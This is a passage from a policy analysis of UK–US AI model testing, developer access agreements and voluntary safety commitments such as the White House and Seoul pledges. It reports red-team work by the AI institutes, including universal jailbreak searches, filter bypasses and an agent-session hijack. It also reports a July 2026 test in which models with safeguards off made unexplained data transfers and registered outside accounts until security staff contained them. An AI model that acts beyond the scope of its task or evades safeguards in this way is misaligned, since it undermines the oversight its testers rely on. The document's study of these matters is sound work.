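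On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) notes that Politico had two sources, one of them a senior administration official. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. There is therefore good evidence that the request was made, but it is less certain which models it covered.

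| Model | Launch | UK testing around launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Start of September, selected US organisations only | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Tested that week |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Probably none before release |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Probably none before release |

The last two rows rely on Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Kelly understood the request to cover the models that both companies had launched two days before Politico's story, but neither company confirmed this to him. Mythos 5.1 is the only clear case.

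The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without UK testing. That doesn't fit easily with the senior official's explanation to Politico that having US agencies review models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". US agencies may have finished reviewing Astra by then, or the policy may have been less uniform than the official suggested.

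The order of events is also uncertain. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) gives the same account but dates the American decision to late September, about three weeks after Anthropic released the model. The White House may have made the request privately weeks before Politico heard of it, or Anthropic may have restricted Mythos 5.1 under the arrangements CNBC described in July.

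It is also unclear how long the restriction lasted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute regained access after 17 days, and others have repeated the figure. Those 17 days run from Politico's report on 24 September to The Telegraph's on 11 October, which revealed the reversal. As far as anyone knows, neither report appeared on the day the restriction began or ended. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been in use without British testing for at least five weeks.

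The number of days matters little for the models launched on 22 September. A developer can use a tester's findings to fix a model before release only if the tester sees the model in time. If the UK institute missed those models, the October reversal came too late for it to test them before release.

### What the British said, and what they left out

In public, the UK government reacted mildly. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, the Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to the model. The British prime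 minister, Andy Burnham, had an opportunity to raise the matter with Trump when they met at the United Nations two days before Politico's story.

There is no public sign that anyone invoked the UK–US memorandum. Butcher credits the reversal to lobbying by a minister. Neither Butcher nor the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), mentions the memorandum. British officials may have cited it in private. But if they had thought it gave them a strong claim, they would have had some reason to say so publicly, unless they feared annoying the White House.

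The memorandum would have been hard to use. Its public summary doesn't promise access to models, although Donelan's announcement mentioned access. Even if the full text does, an American lawyer could have argued that the White House broke no promise between the two institutes by asking private companies for a delay.

The United States may therefore have complied fully with the UK–US memorandum while the UK institute lost what it most wanted. A researcher who checked the memorandum promise by promise would miss the most serious failure of cooperation since the two sides agreed it. By contrast, parties to the Washington Naval Treaty visibly breached it, yet the treaty had a large effect.

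### Why the White House changed course

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give models to the UK institute before releasing them. According to Butcher, the decision covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico's story had named only the first two, so the restriction may have been wider than it first appeared.

British diplomacy is the only explanation the press accounts give directly. The Telegraph said the reversal followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. This is plausible, but the story made Narayan look effective and appeared the day before he gave a speech on AI security. People close to him may have been its source, and if so, they had a reason to exaggerate his part.

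The companies may also have wanted the restriction to end. A skilled outside tester can find flaws that a developer has missed, and Anthropic had said it hoped to extend access quickly. Altman's complaint in June was about limits on customers, so it is weak evidence of his view of British testing. According to Kommersant, Politico reported that the companies had not objected to the request, though they may have complained in private.

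US officials may have decided that they needed the British tests, but the UK institute's usefulness alone doesn't explain the change in October, because the institute was just as useful in September, when the White House was keeping models from it. The UK institute's annual budget is about eight times the $10 million its American counterpart receives, and the US institute had no permanent director, so Narayan could have made a good case that the US needed the tests.

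On 29 September the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, and on 9 October his AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Both measures strengthened oversight inside the United States, which doesn't require foreign testers, although The Straits Times presents the reversal as part of a softer line on international AI safety. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, while Burnham had told the United Nations that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue common international safety standards. The two governments still disagreed about international rules when access returned.

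The restriction might also have ended as planned. The White House had asked the companies to wait until US agencies had tested the models, so sharing could have resumed once the tests were complete. The Telegraph's account doesn't fit this well, because it describes the administration as reversing its decision. But a planned end would look much the same as a reversal to outsiders, particularly to a British minister who had been lobbying for the restriction to end.

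The companies' interests and the value of British testing were probably much the same in late September as in mid-October, so they can't explain the timing by themselves. Lobbying and the broader change in US policy both came at about the right time, but the published accounts don't show which mattered more.

Knowing who else regained access would help explain the reversal. ENISA should have received Mythos 5.1 at about the same time if the White House had relaxed its policy towards all its allies, but should have kept waiting if the White House had made an exception for Britain. The reports of the reversal mention only Britain, which slightly favours diplomacy as the explanation, though a British newspaper would naturally focus on Britain either way.

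The UK institute has continued testing since then. It and Anthropic published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 incident on 23 October, so they were still in contact. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It had tested them with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't arrange, so OpenAI had presumably given it special access. But both models were already in use by December, so the report alone doesn't prove that the institute saw GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The report also doesn't show whether the institute had access to Anthropic's newer models.

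Keegan McBride, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, had called the Mythos 5.1 decision "just the start of what is to come". He also thought it "unserious" for a British AI strategy to rely on the institute for more than another two years. The decision was reversed within weeks, so he may have been too pessimistic about the short term. His longer-term forecast is harder to dismiss, because the White House could make the same request again and the UK institute still has no legal right to a model.

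### Who the US institute answers to

Two former government officials told the Associated Press in November that staff at the US institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed The Information's account that three senior officials from the institute would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier.

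These accounts rely on anonymous sources and differ on details such as whether the arrangement is informal, but they agree that control was moving from the Commerce Department to the White House. If they are right, Cairncross was helping to manage the US institute while his office was asking companies to keep models from the institute's closest foreign partner. Nobody outside the government knows whether the institute's staff supported the request or knew about it beforehand.

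The institute was also in a weak position to object. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the institute's parent agency, has been acting director since then.

By the autumn of 2026, British testers could still persuade American testers to adopt a better method, but the US institute apparently didn't control access to models, so it couldn't promise the British what they most needed. This is a problem for Slaughter's account of transgovernmental networks, which relies on members having their own powers to use at home once a foreign colleague has persuaded them. Verdier expected regulators to put their own governments' interests first when interests conflict, and an institute under direct White House control has even less choice.

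Reciprocity also becomes harder to use. If the UK institute had responded to the September request by sharing less with the US institute, it would have punished colleagues who may have had no part in the decision, and the White House would have noticed only if it valued the information.

The new arrangement could also make some promises more credible. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, and some people told the Associated Press that it might bring the institute more influence and money. If the institute's leaders work beside the officials who control access to models, they may be able to give a British partner a quicker and more reliable answer than a technical agency that has to ask permission.

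Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the institute's findings to suit the technology industry. This might harm a foreign partner more than a delay would, because the partner can't see that a finding is missing. When the US institute was publishing its research, the British could check it against what they received privately. Now they have to trust that nobody has removed unwelcome findings from any results it still shares with them.

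## Testing agreements between institutes and AI developers

Two institutes can test an unreleased model together only if its developer gives them access. Neither the UK institute nor the US one can demand access, and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. Both institutes have therefore made separate agreements with developers, and a promise between the institutes to share access has little effect unless the developers agree.

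### What the companies agreed to

| Agreement | Access to models | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024, later renegotiated | Major new models, before and after release | Announcement |
| US institute with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Tests before and after release, including in classified settings | Announcement |
| UK government with OpenAI, July 2025 | None stated | Full text |
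| UK government with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" | Full text |

The US institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes them as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they included joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the US institute planned to work closely with the UK institute when suggesting safety improvements to the companies. This plan is a small sign that the UK–US memorandum, then four months old, influenced the agreements, though the two institutes might have planned to work together anyway.

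The three agreements of 5 May 2026 extended the arrangement to more companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the institute renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI plan, but doesn't specify which terms changed. Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and experts from other agencies can join the tests. The announcement doesn't say how long the testers keep a model.

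By then the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is about two a month if the count began in August 2024. NIST doesn't say how many took place before release, when a finding is most useful.

Developers promise less in the published British texts. Under the UK science department's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025), OpenAI's work with the institute "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is firmer, because the company promises the institute priority access and the agreement runs for 36 months. But it doesn't define "priority" or specify whether access comes before release. Both documents are voluntary and deal mostly with other subjects, such as AI in public services. The UK has a similar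 memorandum with Anthropic, cited in the footnotes of *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, an official letter about the former prime minister's job at the company.

These memoranda probably don't contain the detailed terms of testing. The department's annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026), says the institute "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers", and Anthropic also refers to an agreement with each institute. Both published memoranda include wording that leaves room for separate binding agreements. Lawyers often add such wording as a precaution, but it may mean that some of the terms, such as those on confidentiality, are legally binding.

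### One test from start to finish

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the fullest public account of a test. From May to August 2025, the UK institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's products to make biological weapons. During the testing, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

OpenAI first gave the institute much more access than customers get. The testers received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, and it could disable individual safeguards to let the testers examine the others separately. This access helped a small team find weaknesses faster, though a real attacker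 would have none of it.

The testers then looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on many harmful requests. When they found a weakness, they reported it to OpenAI, which strengthened the safeguards and let them attack again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special versions of the system to follow up on what the institute had found. The institute's findings filled more than a dozen detailed reports.

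There is no sign that either release had to wait for the institute's approval. OpenAI describes the work as continuous and not tied to a particular launch. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. A universal attack on the whole system now took sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban them before they finished. Such attacks were still possible, but OpenAI released both products. OpenAI decided how much weakness was acceptable, although the institute could tell it how much remained.

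Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar process, in which the company gave both institutes several early versions of its jailbreak filters and the scores the filters assigned to each attempt to bypass them. The teams were in touch daily at critical stages.

A test in July 2026 showed what can happen when an institute and a developer haven't settled enough beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions to find out whether criminals could misuse them. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute started a hacking test on 25 July with live internet access and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute's instructions didn't specify how the models could use the internet. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data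 transfers and contained the activity within about an hour.

The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery. Two of the 19 events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actions included registering accounts with outside companies. The rest involved another developer's models. OpenAI then promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access, and how testers should notify it of incidents. The existing agreement apparently left at least some of this unclear.

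### Findings that led to fixes

| Tester | What it tested | What it found | What the developer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US institute | ChatGPT Agent | A way to take control of the agent's session | Fixed it within one business day |
| UK institute | OpenAI's biological safeguards | Weaknesses described in more than a dozen reports | Changed the product, its enforcement and the training of its filters |
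| Both institutes | Anthropic's jailbreak filters | Several ways around the filters | Patched some and redesigned part of the system |

In the first case, the US institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. Its staff combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The institute had access to the product before release but attacked it more thoroughly afterwards. The early access helped the testers understand the system but did not keep the flaws from reaching the public.

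Anthropic's redesign may be the most important of these fixes. The testers had found an attack that disguised harmful conversations well enough to get past the filters. Anthropic restructured its safeguards against the whole class of attacks instead of blocking only that one. Because this was a bigger decision than an ordinary patch, and Anthropic says the discovery prompted it, the redesign is a clear effect at the highest of the four levels.

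Like NIST, the AI Security Institute takes some of the credit for fixes. It says its work with the two companies on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and helped fix critical ones. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers take credit for fixes made before AI systems came into wide use.

These accounts aren't independent of each other. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs on the same day, and the institutes referred readers to those accounts. Both sides also benefit if people believe testing works, because the company looks responsible and the institute looks useful. Still, the companies admitted specific weaknesses in their own products and named the tests that exposed them, which is much better evidence of the tests' effect than a fix that merely followed a test.

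The UK science department's annual report has less information about fixes. Its permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, writes that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has over 100 technical staff, but he doesn't mention any fixes. The tests may or may not have made any products safer, so the number of models tested is evidence only of activity, the lowest of the four levels of effect.

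Developers would probably have made some of the fixes without the institutes. OpenAI says it ran more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts to attack ChatGPT Agent, and that 16 of these attempts exceeded the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI's engineers used those findings to make fixes before launch. But this testing evidently missed the flaws that the US institute later found, so without the institute, at least those flaws would probably have been fixed later, or only after an attack.

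### The unpublished American framework

Trump's executive order of June 2026 put a more formal system of voluntary reviews on top of these agreements. It centres on a test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. Security agencies design a classified test and set a classified threshold.
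2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", a selected group that gets it early.

Thirty days is short for the kind of testing the UK institute did in 2025. If the two sides met once a week, they would have time for about four rounds of attacks and repairs. The work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted about three months. Measuring hacking ability once takes less time, though, and developers could choose to give the government access earlier.

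A separate framework document sets the rules for confidentiality, security and intellectual property while the government has a model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft and that the White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The order doesn't classify this document, but an official told Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

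The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it, as Hale describes in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of some of the people involved.

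This secrecy makes it almost impossible for outsiders to tell whether companies are keeping their side of the arrangement. If a developer releases a powerful model and nobody announces a review, the public cannot know whether the model fell below the threshold, the developer refused to take part, or the government tested the model in private. In the reputational model, the chance that the public notices a breach is therefore close to zero, so only the government's own reaction gives a company a reason to comply.

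Outsiders also can't check whether the government treats companies equally. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), critics worry that the government may be giving some companies a head start. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies left out of the briefing may have to decide whether to join a scheme they haven't read. The Federation of American Scientists warns that, because the same official sets and applies the standard, nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

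There is a good case for keeping the test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could prepare its model for them, and criminals might learn hacking techniques from the tasks. But this doesn't justify hiding the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which contain no such techniques. The federation proposes that NIST publish those criteria and that research centres with security clearance check the classified standards. The government could do both without revealing the test.

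The secrecy also affects foreign institutes. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, and the UK government didn't answer Axios' questions about it. British testers need to know what the Americans measured to compare results with them, as the institutes did in their joint exercises. The US institute's public reports no longer help, because officials told it to pause them while the government carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

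### Why developers take part

Testing agreements give developers expert help that they would struggle to buy. Anthropic values the governments' knowledge of cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, and OpenAI says the institutes help it find problems it might otherwise miss. The UK government has budgeted £240 million for its institute over four years, and its memorandum with Google DeepMind creates no financial commitments for either side. A company that gives the institute access can therefore benefit from a large public investment at little cost. It can also tell customers that government experts have examined its products.

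Companies may also hope that voluntary testing will make new laws seem less necessary. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) notes that California's legislature was about to vote on a broad AI safety bill when the first American agreements appeared. According to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*, Sam Altman said such testing should happen at the national level, which suggests he preferred national testing to state rules. But California's governor vetoed the bill a month later, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept sharing their models, so stopping that bill can't have been their only reason.

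Government contracts are another possible motive. Redbox, a tool for British civil servants, ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. The published memoranda discuss wider government use of the companies' products alongside work with the institute. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part will neither help nor hurt the company in competing for contracts. This should stop officials from openly rewarding the company for taking part, but it may still expect to benefit from knowing them well.

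By the summer of 2026, developers in the United States also had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The export restrictions on Anthropic's models had shown that the government could hurt a company even if the testing scheme was voluntary.

### What the written agreement adds

All these motives existed before anyone signed an agreement, and in some cases so did the testing. When Google DeepMind signed its memoranda with the UK in December 2025, the two sides had already worked together for two years, including on model testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The new research memorandum expanded the work and includes joint publications and shared access to the company's models and data (Google DeepMind, 2025), but it can't have caused the earlier testing. This is the selection problem again, because the company promised access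 to an institute it was already working with.

The American record is a little more favourable to written agreements. The US institute's first published tests of unreleased models came a few months after its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the institute was new and still hiring, so it might have started testing around then anyway.

Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the UK institute before releasing the model in June 2024, two months before the company's agreement with the US institute. The UK institute shared its results with the US institute, which MeriTalk presents as an example of their partnership. If the US institute had no other access to the model, it may have obtained information through the UK–US memorandum that it couldn't yet get from Anthropic. But Anthropic presumably had to approve the sharing, and it might have been willing to send the results to the US institute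 directly.

The main effect of a written agreement is probably to settle practical questions. A company takes a serious risk when it hands over a model without safeguards, because a leak could help criminals or competitors. Its lawyers will want to know who may use the model, where the testers will keep it, and what they may publish. Once both sides agree on these terms, staff can start the next test without renegotiating everything. The agreement may therefore lead to faster and deeper access even if the company was always willing to allow some testing. Outsiders could check this by comparing how long the company took to provide access before and after signing, but neither side has published those dates.

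The agreements were much less useful when the company's own government objected. Anthropic had an agreement with the UK institute and a long record of working with it, but released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without British testing. In its memorandum with the UK institute, Google DeepMind promised priority access until December 2028. If the White House again asks companies to withhold their models and Google gives the institute access anyway, the memorandum will be a plausible reason.

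## Companies' public safety commitments

Most of the leading AI developers signed voluntary public safety commitments in 2023, 2024 or 2026, and many publish their own safety policies. Chemical companies made similar commitments in 1989. Researchers know much more about how those turned out, because American factories have to report how much they pollute, while there is no comparable record of how carefully AI companies test and secure their models.

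### The chemical industry's pledge

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between companies, so one company's accident hurt the whole industry. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

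In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. The programme's codes contain more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code requires ongoing reductions without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. The association did not require an outside check, and it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

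The study covers 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and compares members with other chemical companies. It weights each chemical by how dangerous it is, using the size of accidental spill that a company must report to the government:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds emitted ÷ reportable spill in pounds)

A spill must be reported at one pound for arsenic and at 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated what each facility would normally emit that year given its size and line of business, and measured how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

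Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, were well known, or polluted more than their peers. Selection ran the other way in the Article VIII case, where governments mostly signed once they had already changed. A polluter has more to gain from a respectable label, and may also have more to learn from other members.

Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, because membership never changed for the rest. The study therefore provides no good evidence that the programme helped its members improve, and only weak evidence that it slowed their progress.

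The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, which the association could have cited as a success. Improvement sped up after 1990, but almost entirely among non-members, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Perhaps the programme made activists and regulators pay more attention to companies outside it, in which case it affected non-members rather than the members it was meant to change. Lenox later gave a simpler explanation in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), attributing the industry's progress to public pressure and more efficient production.

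The data have some weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The codes also cover emergency planning and transport, which factory emissions don't measure.

King and Lenox think that some companies joined for the reputation and did little else. They contrast this with the American nuclear industry, whose self-regulation the scholar Joseph Rees considered highly successful. The industry's own inspection body twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. But nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not be the only reason for the difference.

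The chemical association later replaced its codes and added a security programme that outsiders verify. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business piece by King, cites a government report according to which his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. If so, the pledge became stronger partly because public pollution data let researchers show that it wasn't working.

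### When a promise is more than symbolic

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, asked under what conditions companies follow through on such promises. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for and report their own violations. Short and Toffel compared the later compliance and accidental releases of these facilities with those of facilities that had made no such promise.

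Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators were watching them closely, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, sums this up as the regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". A company that promises reform to escape a penalty may stop once the threat has passed. Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

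Facilities volunteered to make the promise, so some that did may have been better managed from the start. This matters less when comparing only facilities that promised, which is the comparison most relevant to AI. All the facilities in the study were also subject to a binding law and possible inspections, while AI companies that made safety pledges in 2023 were usually subject to neither.

### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

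In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to do the following:

- test models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it without safeguards
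- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what models can and can't do
- study risks to society
- use AI to work on major problems such as climate change

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement.

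| Company | Score |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. They scored lowest on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies got zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and two other companies met one, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but only 17% fits the companies' scores.) The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewards for reporting flaws. This is surprising, because a company that wants people to claim a reward has good reason to advertise it.

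Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%. That average is misleading because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged about 84%. For the others, the full marks added 4 of the 30 possible points, or 13 percentage points, to their total score.

The scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets zero, even though it may have good reason not to, because a detailed description of its defences would help a thief. A company can also earn a point while undermining the promise. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

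The study could not show what the commitments changed even if it measured conduct perfectly, because it has no scores from before the companies signed and none for companies that never signed. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but they need to report that to sell the models. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

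Joining a forum for sharing information was an easier promise to keep than sharing non-public information with the government. All the companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements with the institute. The researchers found no comparable arrangement for the fourteen other companies that had made the same promise.

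Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they did to keep it. They also want to know whether companies acted differently because of it. No one has systematically asked the signatories for this, and the answers would be more informative than another round of scores.

### The Seoul commitments and the companies' frameworks

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The White House commitments had not called for any document by a set date. Each framework had to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below that point. Four more companies joined later.

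In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in March 2025. All twelve had made the Seoul commitments, though Magic and Nvidia joined after the summit.

| Status | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Published before the end of 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published in early 2025, around the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia |
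| Draft at the deadline, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| No policy in METR's count | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their policies before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there can't have caused them. Much better evidence that the commitments had an effect is that several companies with no earlier policy published one within days of the deadline, the Paris summit. It is hard to think of another reason for them all to publish in the same fortnight. They might have written a policy eventually, since European rules were coming, but the commitments probably made them do it sooner. A precise promise with a date seems to have worked for these companies, even though no one could punish them for missing it, but eight others did not publish a policy in time.

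xAI shows how little a published document can mean. Its draft of February 2025 applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing. xAI promised a revised version within three months, missed its own deadline, and published the final version on 20 August. A checklist in February could have counted xAI as compliant.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and the leading ones have done so several times.

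| Company and date | What it loosened | What it tightened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk; may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Introduced reports on whether safeguards are sufficient |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Narrowed the range of insiders its security must be able to stop | Applied its stricter safeguards to a model for the first time |
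| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Nothing major | Added harmful manipulation, and models that might resist human control |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to stop training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance | Promised regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap |

OpenAI said that before lowering any requirement it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. Both companies were describing the same problem: a safety promise puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals have not made it or don't keep it. The Seoul commitments gave no company a way to make the others keep theirs.

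Anthropic's change is more serious, because the promise to stop was the most demanding part of its policy. The company now says it would delay development only under narrower conditions, including being ahead of its rivals. Whether this breaks the Seoul commitments is debatable, because they let each company set its own thresholds. A company can therefore weaken its promises and still comply with the commitments.

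In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later, then a fuller one. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments on transparency. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK institute. It had earlier described the March version as experimental. The Seoul commitments don't say how soon after a release a company must publish its results, or whether an experimental version counts, so neither side could prove its case from the text.

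These disputes show one benefit of publishing frameworks, because outsiders could compare versions and see that OpenAI and Anthropic had loosened theirs. If Mistral or Zhipu had relaxed an internal rule in the same period, nobody outside the company would have known.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the chief executives or other leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that the accord's title uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

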